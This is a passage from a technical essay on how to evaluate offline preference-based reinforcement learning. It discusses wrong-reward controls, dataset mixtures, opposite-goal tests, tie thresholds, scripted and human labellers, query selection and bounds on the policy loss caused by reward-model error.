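Kang and Oh chose the medium-replay datasets because policies trained on them cannot learn the tasks from incorrect rewards, a property they call crucial for evaluating offline RL. They did not repeat the test with zero, random or negated rewards on their own algorithm, Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO).

This matters because APPO works differently from IQL. It trains a value function $Q$ by minimising

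$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\Delta(\sigma_1) - \Delta(\sigma_2)\right|\,\right]$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the value of the policy's action $\pi(s)$ relative to the recorded action $a$. In the second term, $\Delta(\sigma)$ is the sum of $Q(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ over a segment $\sigma$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $V$ is a second value network. Minimising this term keeps the values consistent with the learned reward. The policy then chooses actions with high $Q$ values.

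If $\hat r$ is zero everywhere, the first term still favours the recorded actions. Kang and Oh say adversarial methods in ordinary offline RL inspired this approach and cite the work that introduced ATAC. Since ATAC often did well with wrong rewards, APPO could be less sensitive to the reward than IQL on the same data.

The lack of a zero-reward run of APPO makes some of its results hard to interpret. With 500 labels, APPO swept the object into the hole in 24.1 per cent of trials, about the same as IQL with zero reward, so its learned reward may have contributed nothing on that task. APPO pressed the button behind a wall in 64.3 per cent of trials, compared with 1.7 per cent for IQL with zero reward. The learned reward is much more likely to have helped there, though this is also untested.

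Kang and Oh could have run this control with about 120 to 160 hours of training. They report that each training session took three to four hours, and running APPO with zero reward on all eight replay datasets, with the five seeds they used elsewhere, would take 40 sessions. A constant reward would need no separate runs, because it cancels out of the second term when the two segments have the same length.

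Kang and Oh also built medium-expert datasets for turning the dial and for sweeping an object into a hole. They mixed the data in the same proportions as Choi and colleagues but matched the sizes of the replay datasets. The earlier medium-expert check had covered closing a box, sweeping and hammering, so nobody had tested wrong rewards on medium-expert data for these two tasks. APPO's best result was 39.2 per cent, on the dial with 1,000 labels. Kang and Oh report no true-reward score for comparison, so this result could reflect a weak reward model or recordings that would yield a poor policy even with the true reward.

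Other researchers have changed the data mixture to suit their own questions. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short reason to each preference label, such as that the arm lifts the puck cleanly. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses these reasons to keep the reward model from relying on features that only happen to accompany preferred behaviour. The table compares the numbers of trajectories per task in their Meta-World mixture and the two described above.

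| Source of the recordings | Li and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, medium-expert | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on the task | 110 | 50 | 400 |
| Same expert, other positions | – | 50 | 100 |
| Expert on another task | – | 100 | 100 |
| Random actions | – | 200 | 100 |
| Half expert, half random | – | 200 | – |
| Noise added to the expert on the task (standard deviation) | 0 or 0.5 | 1 | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 |

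Hwang and colleagues' 2026 mixture takes more than half of its trajectories from an expert on the right task, with less noise than in Choi and colleagues' recipe. They chose this mixture to obtain a wide range of reasons. When most recordings were random or poor, few came near the goal, so reasons about the last stages of the task rarely appeared. A dataset for preference learning has to provide informative comparisons and also make the policy depend on the reward, and these two needs can favour different proportions of expert data.

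The larger share of competent behaviour makes a wrong-reward control more important. Hwang and colleagues argue that imitation would not be enough because their recordings vary in quality. As evidence, they report that policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards did better than behaviour cloning on ManiSkill, another robot simulator. They do not report results with zero, random or negated rewards.

Their Meta-World experiment includes something close to such a control. They tested the reward models on picking up and placing a puck, a task for which the models had received no labels. Two baseline models predicted preferences on this task with about 55 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the two versions of ReCouPLe reached 63 and 66 per cent. The policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also performed better, and the correlation between accuracy and policy success across the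 models was 0.92. This suggests that the reward affected the policy on this dataset. The evidence is limited, however, because the comparison involves only four reward models, and a model with near-chance accuracy can make systematic errors that do more harm than a zero reward.

Researchers still use D4RL. For example, *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, reports normalised D4RL scores. Keeping the older datasets makes results comparable with earlier papers, but many of these datasets are insensitive to the reward.

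### Are mixed datasets realistic?

Real recordings often come from people or controllers that were trying to do the task well. A company that records its warehouse operators, for example, will collect many hours of competent driving and very little random steering. A critic could therefore object that if a third of a dataset's trajectories are random and others come from a different task, it tests reward models under conditions that few users will meet. On real data, the differences between the models might hardly matter.

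The objection is right about the performance of a complete system. Someone who wants to know how well a policy trained on the operators' recordings will drive should use those recordings, and can legitimately benefit from their bias towards good behaviour. If a zero reward gives the same policy on such data, it may be sensible to skip the preference labels and save their cost.

The purpose of comparing reward models, by contrast, is to find out which one better represents what people want, and a dataset that produces the same policy with every reward cannot show this. The difference between models matters once someone reuses one with less careful recordings, as in the warehouse example. A mixed dataset reproduces that change of conditions in a simulator, where a bad policy does no damage.

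This reply does not show that the rankings carry over to real data. In the medium-expert recipe, a third of the trajectories are purely random. If a researcher draws pairs of equally long trajectories at random, 56 per cent of the pairs include at least one random trajectory. Fewer than 1 per cent, or three or four pairs in 500, compare two recordings of the expert on the right task. A reward model can do well on such data by learning to tell purposeful movement from random movement. With competent operators, it would have to judge between two reasonable ways of driving, and success on the mixed data is little evidence that it can.

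In Hwang and colleagues' mixture, about a third of random pairs would compare two recordings of the expert doing the right task. These comparisons are closer to the judgements needed for competent data, but the larger share of good behaviour could also make the policy depend less on the reward. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same mixture will be best both for learning the reward and for making the policy depend on it.

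A series of datasets would reveal more than a single mixture. Because the medium-expert recipe uses scripted controllers, a researcher could vary the share of expert trajectories from almost none to almost all, and train with the true reward, a zero reward and the learned rewards on each dataset. The results would show where the reward starts to matter and whether the ranking of reward models holds as the data become more realistic. Kang and Oh varied the size of the replay datasets while fixing the number of labels at 1,000, and found that APPO responded more steadily than the standard IQL-based method. They did not vary the composition, which matters more for this objection.

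## Tasks that the recorded behaviour does not already solve

A benchmark designer can change the goal rather than the mixture of recordings. Suppose the only recordings from a warehouse are of delivery trips, and the new task is to patrol the aisles in a loop. Every stretch of the loop appears in some delivery, but no driver went all the way round, so a policy that copies the drivers won't patrol. Learning to patrol requires a reward that favours the right stretches and an algorithm that can stitch them together.

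Shin and colleagues built several simulated tasks of this type, choosing goals that require a reward at every step rather than just a signal for reaching some final state.

### Mazes, orbits and shapes

In the medium maze from Maze2D, Shin and colleagues marked a region in the middle that the ball should avoid on its way to the goal. After 25 comparisons, which they chose because several reward models disagreed about them, the learned policy took a longer route to the goal and stayed out of the region.

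Shin and colleagues support this with a picture of the policy's trajectories, but they don't report how often the ball entered the region or include a wrong-reward baseline. A zero reward would be a weak baseline, because their audit had found that policies trained without the true reward do badly in this maze. Such a policy would probably fail to reach the goal, whether or not it avoided the region. A better comparison would be a policy trained only to reach the goal. If that policy also avoided the region, the preferences about the region would have changed nothing.

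For the other maze tasks, Shin and colleagues used D4RL's open maze, with recordings of a ball moving between random points on a five-by-three grid. They trained policies to circle the maze counter-clockwise, circle it clockwise, trace a digital 2, trace a Z, and stay near the top. One of the researchers labelled the comparisons for the counter-clockwise orbit by looking at drawings of the segments. No recorded segment contains a complete orbit, but the learned policy circled the maze continuously.

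An orbit has no final state, so a reward for reaching a goal cannot describe it. Orbits in the two directions pass through the same positions, so a reward that distinguishes them has to depend on the ball's velocity as well as its position.

Imitation is not enough when a task requires several correct choices in a row. Suppose the ball must turn the right way at four corners to complete a lap, and in the recordings it does so a third of the time at each corner. A policy that copies the recordings completes a lap about once in 81 attempts, while one that always picks the right turn completes every lap, even though each turn may come from a different recording.

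The orbits and shapes also lack wrong-reward baselines, and the evidence for them is again pictures of trajectories. The published figures show the counter-clockwise orbit but not the clockwise one.

### CartPole behaviours from random recordings

Shin and colleagues measured their results more precisely in CartPole. They used the 1,000 random 200-step trajectories described earlier to learn three behaviours: balancing the pole, swinging it clockwise like a windmill as fast as possible, and doing the same counter-clockwise. All three required the cart to stay near the middle of the track.

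The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, on which each behaviour occurred. Balancing means the pole is within 24 degrees of upright. The windmill scores count the steps on which the pole is turning in the right direction. All three scores count only steps on which the cart is in view.

| Behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Clockwise windmill | 71.4 | 128.2 |
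| Counter-clockwise windmill | 72.1 | 190.4 |

Shin and colleagues report no results for a policy trained with a wrong reward on these tasks either, but the scores of the recordings are a rough substitute. AWR with zero reward clones the recordings, and a perfect clone of a random controller would score about the same as the recordings. An imperfect clone might score higher or lower, because small errors could make it push the cart one way more often than the other.

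Much of the improvement in the windmill score from 71 to 128 could come from keeping the cart in view. In the recordings, the clockwise and counter-clockwise steps add up to 143.5. Since the pole is nearly always turning, the cart must have been in view about 72 per cent of the time. A policy that kept the cart in view throughout and let the pole swing back and forth would score about 100 in each direction. With a counter-clockwise score of 190, the policy almost certainly learned the direction. Neither score shows whether the pole turned quickly, although the preferences favoured speed.

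The balancing policy kept the pole up almost five times as long as the random controller did, but for only 56 per cent of the episode. Without a policy trained on the true reward, there is no way to tell whether the reward model, the recordings or the offline algorithm caused the shortfall.

### Opposite goals as a control

The two windmills provide a control that does not require training with a wrong reward. At each step the pole can turn clockwise or counter-clockwise, but not both, so any single policy's two scores total at most 200. A learner that ignores the reward produces the same policy for both goals, apart from chance differences between training runs. The learned policies scored 128.2 and 190.4, and their total of 318.6 is more than any single policy could achieve, so the preferences must have changed the behaviour.

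With only a few training runs, a learner that ignores the reward might appear to satisfy both goals by chance, spinning the pole clockwise in one run and counter-clockwise in the next. Over many runs its average total still cannot exceed 200, so each goal needs several random seeds. Shin and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds.

When one goal's reward is exactly the negative of the other's, the control is closely related to the negated-reward test. Let $\pi_+$ be the policy trained for the reward $r$, and $\pi_-$ the policy trained for $-r$. Scoring each policy on its own goal and adding the results gives

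$$J_r(\pi_+) + J_{-r}(\pi_-) = J_r(\pi_+) - J_r(\pi_-)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in performance from negating the reward. With learned rewards, the pair of goals tests more of the method, because a labeller or scripted teacher reverses the preferences and the reward model has to learn each goal from its own labels. But like the negated reward, the pair cannot distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

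An evaluator has to report scores both for a task that the recorded behaviour already solves and for one that it doesn't. On D4RL's Hopper data, for instance, a policy could do well at hopping forwards while ignoring the reward, and only its failure to hop backwards would show this.

Opposite goals can also help locate the cause of a failure. The two windmills are mirror images, and the random recordings contain almost equal amounts of each. The large difference between the learned scores therefore probably comes from the reward models or from chance in training, rather than from the data or the difficulty of the task.

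### One exploratory dataset, many goals

The same reasoning extends to larger sets of goals. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, introduced ExORL, a way to build datasets that can serve many goals. It has three steps:

1. An agent explores an environment without any task reward, and the researchers store its transitions.
2. For each goal, a reward function assigns a reward to every stored transition.
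3. An offline algorithm trains a separate policy on each relabelled copy of the data.

Yarats and colleagues collected data with nine exploration methods. One acts at random. Others seek out transitions that a model predicts badly, try to cover as many different states as possible, or learn a varied set of skills. A typical dataset contains a million transitions from one of the bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite. They relabelled the data with known reward functions, but a reward model could supply the rewards instead.

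For comparison, Yarats and colleagues also used the stored experience of an agent that had learned to make the Walker stand. They trained policies on each dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping. Average performance was 106 per cent higher with the exploratory data. Behaviour cloning worked fairly well when the data came from an agent trained on the same task, but it failed on exploratory data and on new tasks.

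The goals in a control also have to exclude each other. Yarats and colleagues trained further agents on a task reward plus an exploration bonus. Data from a Walker that had learned to stand this way were good enough to learn walking, but data from a Cheetah that had learned to run forwards were not good enough to learn running backwards. They point out that standing is a prerequisite for walking, whereas running forwards and running backwards cover very different states. Standing and walking would therefore make a poor control, because a single policy can do reasonably well at both.

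A partly exploratory dataset can be enough. Yarats and colleagues replaced a quarter of a task-specific dataset with exploratory episodes and trained TD3, a standard algorithm not adapted for offline use. It did nearly as well on the new task as with exploratory data alone. Behaviour cloning and TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions, did not make good use of the mixture.

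### Preference tasks on exploratory data

In June 2026, Yang, Hsu and colleagues built 16 preference tasks on ExORL data in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They chose this data to avoid the "survival instinct" that Li and colleagues had found on D4RL. The tasks cover different gaits for the Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped bodies, and four goals in PointMass, where a ball must reach the centre of a given room in a four-room maze. The four tasks for each body or maze share one dataset of five million transitions.

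Their method, FB-PbRL, first trains on the recordings without any preferences. It learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product estimates how often a policy will visit each state in the future. A vector $z$ then specifies the goal, and the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

With a known reward, $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data. With preferences, the method searches for a $z$ that fits the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry model with $z^\top B(\sigma)$ in place of a segment's total reward, where $B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B$ over the segment. Yang and colleagues say their method uses no reward model, but in their derivation $z$ corresponds to a reward that is linear in $B$. The method then fine-tunes $F$, $B$ and the policy for the chosen goal.

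With 2,000 comparisons per task, FB-PbRL scored higher than five existing preference methods on 15 of the 16 tasks. The table compares the scores of FB-PbRL and four of those methods with the most a single policy could earn across conflicting goals. Each step earns at most 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The Cheetah cannot move forwards and backwards at once, and the ball can be in only one room at a time, so a single policy's scores should add up to no more than about 1,000 in either case. OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method, and LiRE is Choi and colleagues' listwise method.

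| Method | Cheetah, walk forwards | Cheetah, walk backwards | Cheetah total | Total for the four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 285.1 | 378.2 | 663.3 | 65.2 |
| OPRL | 445.1 | 445.5 | 890.6 | 1,349.8 |
| CLARIFY | 446.5 | 439.3 | 885.8 | 1,271.0 |
| LiRE | 419.3 | 589.7 | 1,009.0 | 409.2 |
| FB-PbRL | 920.3 | 983.3 | 1,903.6 | 2,283.4 |

FB-PbRL far exceeds the limit on both sets of goals, so its preferences clearly changed the policy. OPRL and CLARIFY exceed it in the maze but not on the Cheetah. A total below the limit is inconclusive, because a policy that ignored the reward would probably score much less than 1,000. Even FB-PbRL totals only 583.4 for running forwards and backwards, which are harder to learn.

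The comparison tables contain no policy trained with a zero, random or negated reward. Such a baseline would help readers interpret the weaker results. On each of the four Walker tasks, for example, the five existing methods scored within about 11 per cent of one another even though they use preferences in different ways, so their policies may have depended very little on the preferences. These controls would take little compute for the version of FB-PbRL without fine-tuning, because its policy takes $z$ as an input. An evaluator could replace $z$ with $-z$ or a random vector and run the same network again.

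FB-PbRL's lead also can't be attributed to preference learning alone, because the methods train their policies differently. OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE use IQL, which learns only from recorded actions, while FB-PbRL uses a TD3-style update without that restriction. Yarats and colleagues had found that, on exploratory data, TD3 usually beat three algorithms designed for offline use.

An ablation by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They combined the same pre-trained functions with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. On the Walker tasks, the best existing method averaged 253.8, this variant 600.6, and FB-PbRL 762.9. The variant retained about two-thirds of FB-PbRL's lead over the best existing method on the Walker tasks, but less than 40 per cent on the Quadruped tasks.

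### When a policy fails on a new goal

A policy can only stitch together behaviour that the recordings contain. FB-PbRL scored 926.6 for the top-left room of the maze, where the ball starts, but 6.2 for the bottom-right room, which the exploring agent had rarely visited.

Yang and colleagues also ran five methods that receive the true rewards of 10,000 transitions, and the best averaged only 236.1 for the bottom-right room. Even accurate rewards were not enough, which supports the explanation that coverage is the main problem. A low score there is weak evidence about a reward model's quality, so a designer should drop the goal or collect more data.

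More exploration does not always help. In one of Yarats and colleagues' tasks, where a Jaco robot arm has to reach a target, random actions produced better data than any of the more sophisticated exploration methods. Those methods led the arm to spend time outside its useful workspace.

Even when the data contain every piece of behaviour a task needs, the offline algorithm may not be able to combine them. Yarats and colleagues found that TD3+BC, which was strongest on data from a single task, had trouble on exploratory data even with the true reward. If a benchmark used only such an algorithm, a good reward model might look bad. Every new goal therefore needs a run with the true reward and the same algorithm. If that run fails, the task cannot test reward models in that configuration. Yarats and colleagues claim only that their datasets pose a different challenge from earlier ones, not that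 they are better benchmarks.

Running with the true reward is impossible if the goal exists only in a labeller's head, as with the hand-labelled orbit. The designer then has to write down a measure of success, preferably before training any policies. Otherwise, an evaluator who looks at the trajectories first may accept whatever shape they happen to make. For orbits, one possible measure is the number of counter-clockwise laps,

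$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_t \Delta\varphi_t$$

where $\Delta\varphi_t$ is the change in the ball's angle around the centre of the maze at step $t$. Clockwise laps count as negative, so the scores for the two directions are exact opposites. The measure would also need a minimum distance from the centre, because a ball making tiny circles there could otherwise complete many laps without patrolling anything.

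## Choosing preference labels and the feedback budget

Even when the dataset and the goal make the reward matter, the labels can make two different reward learners look equally good. Choi and colleagues gave an ordinary reward model and their method, LiRE, 500 comparisons each on medium-replay datasets that had passed the wrong-reward test. The resulting policies opened a drawer in 98.1 per cent of trials with the ordinary model and 99.4 per cent with LiRE. For pressing a button behind a wall, the figures were 0.1 and 79.1 per cent. Five hundred comparisons were therefore ample for both methods on the drawer task, but enough only for LiRE on the button task.

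### Segments and ties

Choi and colleagues' segments last 25 steps, or 5 per cent of a standard Meta-World episode. Each label compares the total rewards of two segments, so it doesn't identify which steps made the difference. Shorter segments would narrow down those steps, but a person would see less of the behaviour. Five hundred separate pairs contain at most 25,000 steps, while the replay datasets have 100,000 or more, so the reward model has to generalise from a small sample.

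Comparing segments may also work poorly for some goals. With 15 comparisons in the medium maze, Shin and colleagues could not match the performance of the policy trained on the true reward. They suggest this is because the destination matters more than the path.

The scripted teacher's label doesn't show how far apart the two segments' totals are. Totals range from 0 to 250, and a lead of 13 produces the same label as a lead of 200. A lead below 12.5 counts as a tie, and training then pulls the two predicted totals together.

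Ties add information as long as they are not too common. Suppose an error-free teacher declares a share $t$ of pairs tied and splits the rest evenly between the two segments. The average information in a label, in bits, is

$$h(t) + (1-t), \qquad h(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$$

The answer to a yes-or-no question contains one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. A preference label contains 1 bit on average if no pairs are tied, 1.58 bits if a third are tied, and only 0.57 bits if 90 per cent are. A wide threshold for ties could therefore waste much of the feedback budget on a dataset full of similar failures.

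LiRE depends on fine distinctions because it builds a ranked list. It compares each new segment with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the new segment's place. A tie puts both segments in the same group. Every pair in the finished list becomes a training example, which yields about 11 pairs per label.

A wider tie threshold makes this list coarser, and Choi and colleagues found that LiRE did better with smaller thresholds. With the usual threshold of 12.5, a policy trained with LiRE pressed the button from above in 67.2 per cent of trials, compared with 36.9 per cent for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Both used a linear score function, a version of the Bradley-Terry model without the exponential. With a threshold of 25, the two performed about equally, so a researcher who had chosen that threshold would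 have seen no advantage in ranking.

Grouping also introduces errors. Two segments that each tie with a third can differ by almost 25, but LiRE treats them as equal.

### Imperfect scripted teachers

The tie threshold comes from a benchmark for online learning, in which the agent practises in the environment while a teacher labels its behaviour. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that perfect teachers are unrealistic and tested algorithms with six scripted ones:

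| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the segment with the higher true total |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random, favouring the better segment more strongly when its lead is large |
| Mistake | Reverses 10 per cent of labels, however large the lead |
| Skip | Refuses to compare two segments if both have low totals |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

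The stochastic teacher draws its preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, with each segment's total replaced by $\beta R_\gamma(\sigma)$, where

$$R_\gamma(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the segment length and $\beta$ sets how rational the teacher is. Labels are uniformly random when $\beta$ is 0, and the teacher never errs when $\beta$ is very large. The stochastic teacher uses $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The myopic teacher never chooses at random but uses $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 25-step segment, it would give the first step 8 per cent of the weight of the last step, and the final ten steps would get 70 per cent of the total.

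The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. On Choi and colleagues' Meta-World scale, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ would mislabel about one in 270,000 pairs with a lead of 12.5. It would mislabel 12 per cent of pairs with a lead of 2, which is more typical of tasks with rewards of at most 1 per step. A benchmark should therefore report the teacher's error rate as well as $\beta$.

Lee and colleagues tested two online algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. Both learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On the harder Quadruped task, the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the oracle. This differs from the LiRE results, which favored finer labels, but the two studies also used different learners and thresholds.

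According to *RIME* (2024), which restates B-Pref's rules, the tie threshold is 0.1 times the segment length times the current policy's average reward per step. It therefore rises as the agent improves. Offline learning has no practising agent to set it, so Choi and colleagues fixed it at the value for medium performance, an average reward of 5 per step:

$$0.1 \times 25 \times 5 = 12.5$$

Their experiments include B-Pref's ties and random mistakes, but not its skipped pairs or myopic judgement. Shin and colleagues used an error-free teacher in their D4RL experiments.

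Leaving out the myopic teacher matters because its errors are systematic. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but more myopic labels would only make the reward model learn the teacher's bias more accurately. An offline benchmark that tests only random mistakes can't show how such a bias affects a reward learner.

### Noise and the number of labels

Choi and colleagues reversed each preference with probability $p$ of up to 0.3 and turned each tie into a preference with the same probability. If both segments are equally likely to be better and there are no ties, a label contains $1-h(p)$ bits. This is 0.53 bits at a 10 per cent error rate and 0.12 bits at 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, a learner would therefore need at least eight labels to get as much information as from one correct label.

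This noise reduced LiRE's performance less than that of the ordinary reward model with the linear score function. In the lever task, LiRE did better with 30 per cent noise than the ordinary model did with none. This is somewhat surprising, since one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong part of the list and create many wrong training pairs. A comparison using only perfect labels would not have shown this difference in robustness.

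Choi and colleagues also varied the budget from 50 to 2,000 comparisons on three tasks. The ordinary model with the standard exponential never exceeded 50 per cent success. On the task with the button behind a wall, LiRE with 100 comparisons beat both this model with 2,000 and the policy trained on the true reward.

A learner that seems to need more labels may only need more training. With 500 labels, the ordinary model closed the box in 10.3 per cent of trials. Doubling the labels raised this to 17.1 per cent, but training the reward model for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 raised it to 31.8 per cent. Using the same number of epochs for each method may also favour LiRE, which has about 11 times as many training pairs and so receives about 11 times as many updates if an epoch is one pass through all the pairs. A fair comparison therefore gives each method enough training as well as the same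 number of labels.

At the other extreme, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten comparisons of 50-step segments. On an object-pushing task, its method had a normalised score of 59.1, against 57.5 for zero reward and 10.6 for OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method. With so few labels, a learned reward can be much worse than zero reward, and even the best method may barely improve on it.

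### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are scarce, a learner can ask for the most useful ones. Shin and colleagues trained an ensemble of seven reward models and looked for pairs on which the models disagreed. If a fraction $p$ of the models prefers the first segment, the disagreement is

$$p(1-p)$$

It is 0 when all seven agree, 0.12 when one dissents and 0.24 when they split four to three.

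Their alternative was information gain, the amount by which a label $Y$ should reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters $\theta$, given the data $D$:

$$I(\theta;Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(Y \mid \theta, D)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. If four models give the first segment a 95 per cent chance of winning and three give it 5 per cent, the information gain is 0.70 bits. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent instead, the gain is almost zero, although the disagreement is still 0.24. Choosing pairs by information gain therefore avoids those that every model rates as nearly even.

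With AWR, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement produced better policies than choosing them at random on four of the five D4RL datasets that Shin and colleagues selected. In the medium maze, disagreement scored 86.4 and random queries 71.6, where 100 is the score with the true reward. On the traffic-merging dataset, random queries scored higher, 110.1 to 89.0, although Shin and colleagues write in their conclusion that disagreement did better on all five. With CQL, disagreement did worse than random queries in both mazes. These averages are over only three seeds, but they suggest that the best way to choose queries may depend on the offline algorithm.

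OPRIDE chooses queries for their effect on the policy. It trains a value function on each of several learned rewards, then selects the pair for which two value functions differ most about how much better one segment is than the other. The aim is to avoid spending labels on parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing ten queries while keeping their policy-training method the same:

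| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Sweep an object off the table | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Pick an object from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Reach a position | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

In the peg task, the choice of ten pairs changed the score by more than 65 points. In the sweeping task, random queries did no better than a zero reward, which scored 29.0.

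Differences this large can confound a comparison of reward models. If one model is trained on queries selected for it and another on random ones, the first may perform better because of its labels. Using the same selection rule for both doesn't fix this, because each model will be uncertain about different pairs and so be trained on different labels. Researchers should instead select the pairs once, label them once and give every model the same set. Random pairs are the safest choice, since pairs selected by one model target that model's own uncertainties. To compare query methods, researchers should use the same reward model with each method and let the pairs vary.

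LiRE can't use a fixed set of random pairs, because each answer determines its next comparison. Choi and colleagues therefore tested the list and the score function separately. On the box-closing task, collecting labels in a list raised success from 10.3 to 22.7 per cent with the exponential score function and from 11.3 to 51.5 per cent with the linear one.

### Labels from people

Shin and colleagues recruited six people to teach a goal location in the medium maze. Each person answered 100 queries, and each policy used 15 of the labels. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and chose 15 by ensemble disagreement, the policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for a policy trained with the true reward. AWR scored far lower in the same maze without reward information, so the human labels clearly mattered. With them, the policy closed about 87 per cent of the gap between the random policy's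 score and the true-reward score, compared with 86 per cent with the scripted teacher's labels.

Active selection made no difference here, as 15 labels chosen at random from the pool scored 122.5. When each person's labels were used separately, random selection did slightly better on average, scoring 119.8 against 117.3 for active selection. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pools, which offered few especially informative pairs. All six participants also taught a ball to circle the open maze, but the evidence is a picture of the resulting path.

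Choi and colleagues collected 200 labels for each of several methods on a new dataset for pressing a button from above. With the linear score function, the policy succeeded in 90.7 per cent of trials with LiRE and 43.3 per cent with the ordinary reward model. One of the paper's authors, who knew the task and the method, gave all the labels. The published wrong-reward checks don't cover this dataset, so it is unclear how much of either score came from the recordings.

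Six participants and one author are too few to show how people in general would label these tasks. Neither paper reports how often the human labels disagreed with the true reward, so the results also can't show which scripted error rate would be realistic.

### Controls for methods without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. DPPO (Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization) trains a policy directly from preferences, and IPL (Inverse Preference Learning) learns action values from them. Neither relabels the recordings with rewards, so a researcher can't substitute zeros at that step. The natural alternative is to change the labels:

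| Wrong reward | Matching labels | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Make every pair a tie | No segment is better than another |
| Random | Shuffle the labels among the pairs | Preferences are unrelated to the task |
| Negated | Reverse every preference and keep the ties | Worse behaviour looks better |

This matching is an inference from how the methods learn, not an established protocol. It could also improve tests of ordinary reward models. Unlike independent random rewards, a network trained on shuffled labels would share the real model's rescaling and tendency to make systematic errors.

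Extending Choi and colleagues' noise experiment to $p = 0.5$ would leave some information in the labels. Preferences would become random, but half the ties would remain and no preference would become a tie, so a tie would still correctly identify two similar segments. Shuffling the labels removes this information while keeping the overall share of ties. LiRE and active methods choose queries based on earlier answers, so for them the teacher would have to answer at random from the start, with ties at their usual rate.

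The random-label control needs several repetitions, especially with small budgets. Ten random answers to pairs without ties have about a 5 per cent chance of matching the true preferences at least eight times, and a policy trained on such a set could do well by luck.

Choi and colleagues' results for DPPO show why the shuffled-label control would be useful. DPPO opened the drawer in 35.9 per cent of trials with 500 labels and 36.5 per cent with 1,000. IQL with zero reward opened it in 25.7 per cent, but IQL trains its policy differently, so it is not a proper baseline for DPPO. If DPPO with shuffled labels also opened the drawer about 36 per cent of the time, the preferences would have made no measurable difference.

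## Reading a policy score as evidence about the reward model

A policy's score depends on the reward model, the recordings, the policy algorithm and chance. Even if only the reward model affected the score, a good score would be weaker evidence about the reward model than a bad score.

### What an error in the reward can cost

Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one and $e = r - \hat r$ the error. Suppose the policy algorithm is exact, so that among all the policies the data allow, it finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest learned return. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy in the same set with the highest true return. For every policy, the true return is the learned return plus the return of the error, so the cost of using the learned reward is

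$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \left[J_e(\pi^*) - J_e(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\right]$$

The second bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return. The loss is therefore at most the first bracket, which is the reward model's error in the difference in return between the two policies.

Only errors at states and actions that one of these policies visits can contribute to that bracket. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which either policy visits any state and action more often than the recordings do, with later steps discounted. If $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the dataset, then

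$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\,|e(s,a)|\,\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 2$ and an average error of 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 4, on a scale where returns can reach 100. With $C = 12$, it is at most 24. The earlier bound by Li and colleagues uses the largest error in the data and needs no coverage factor. This one uses the average error, which is easier to measure, but it becomes useless if a policy reaches situations the recordings don't cover.

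When episodes have a fixed length, multiplying the learned reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change what an exact algorithm chooses. An evaluator can therefore rescale and shift $\hat r$ to fit $r$ as closely as possible before measuring the error.

Even a large error in the reward model does no harm unless it changes which available policy ranks first. Suppose the data allow three policies with true returns of 90, 60 and 20. A reward model that predicts 50, 49 and 48 has absolute errors totaling 79, but it still ranks the best policy first. Another that predicts 85, 86 and 20 has errors totaling only 31, but it ranks the second policy first, whose true return is 30 lower than the best policy's.

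With an exact algorithm, a large loss therefore proves that the reward model has large errors. A small loss may mean that the model is accurate, or that a good policy still ranks first despite its errors. Real algorithms only approximate the best policy, so the second bracket can be positive and a large loss may come from the algorithm.

### What labels on whole trajectories can guarantee

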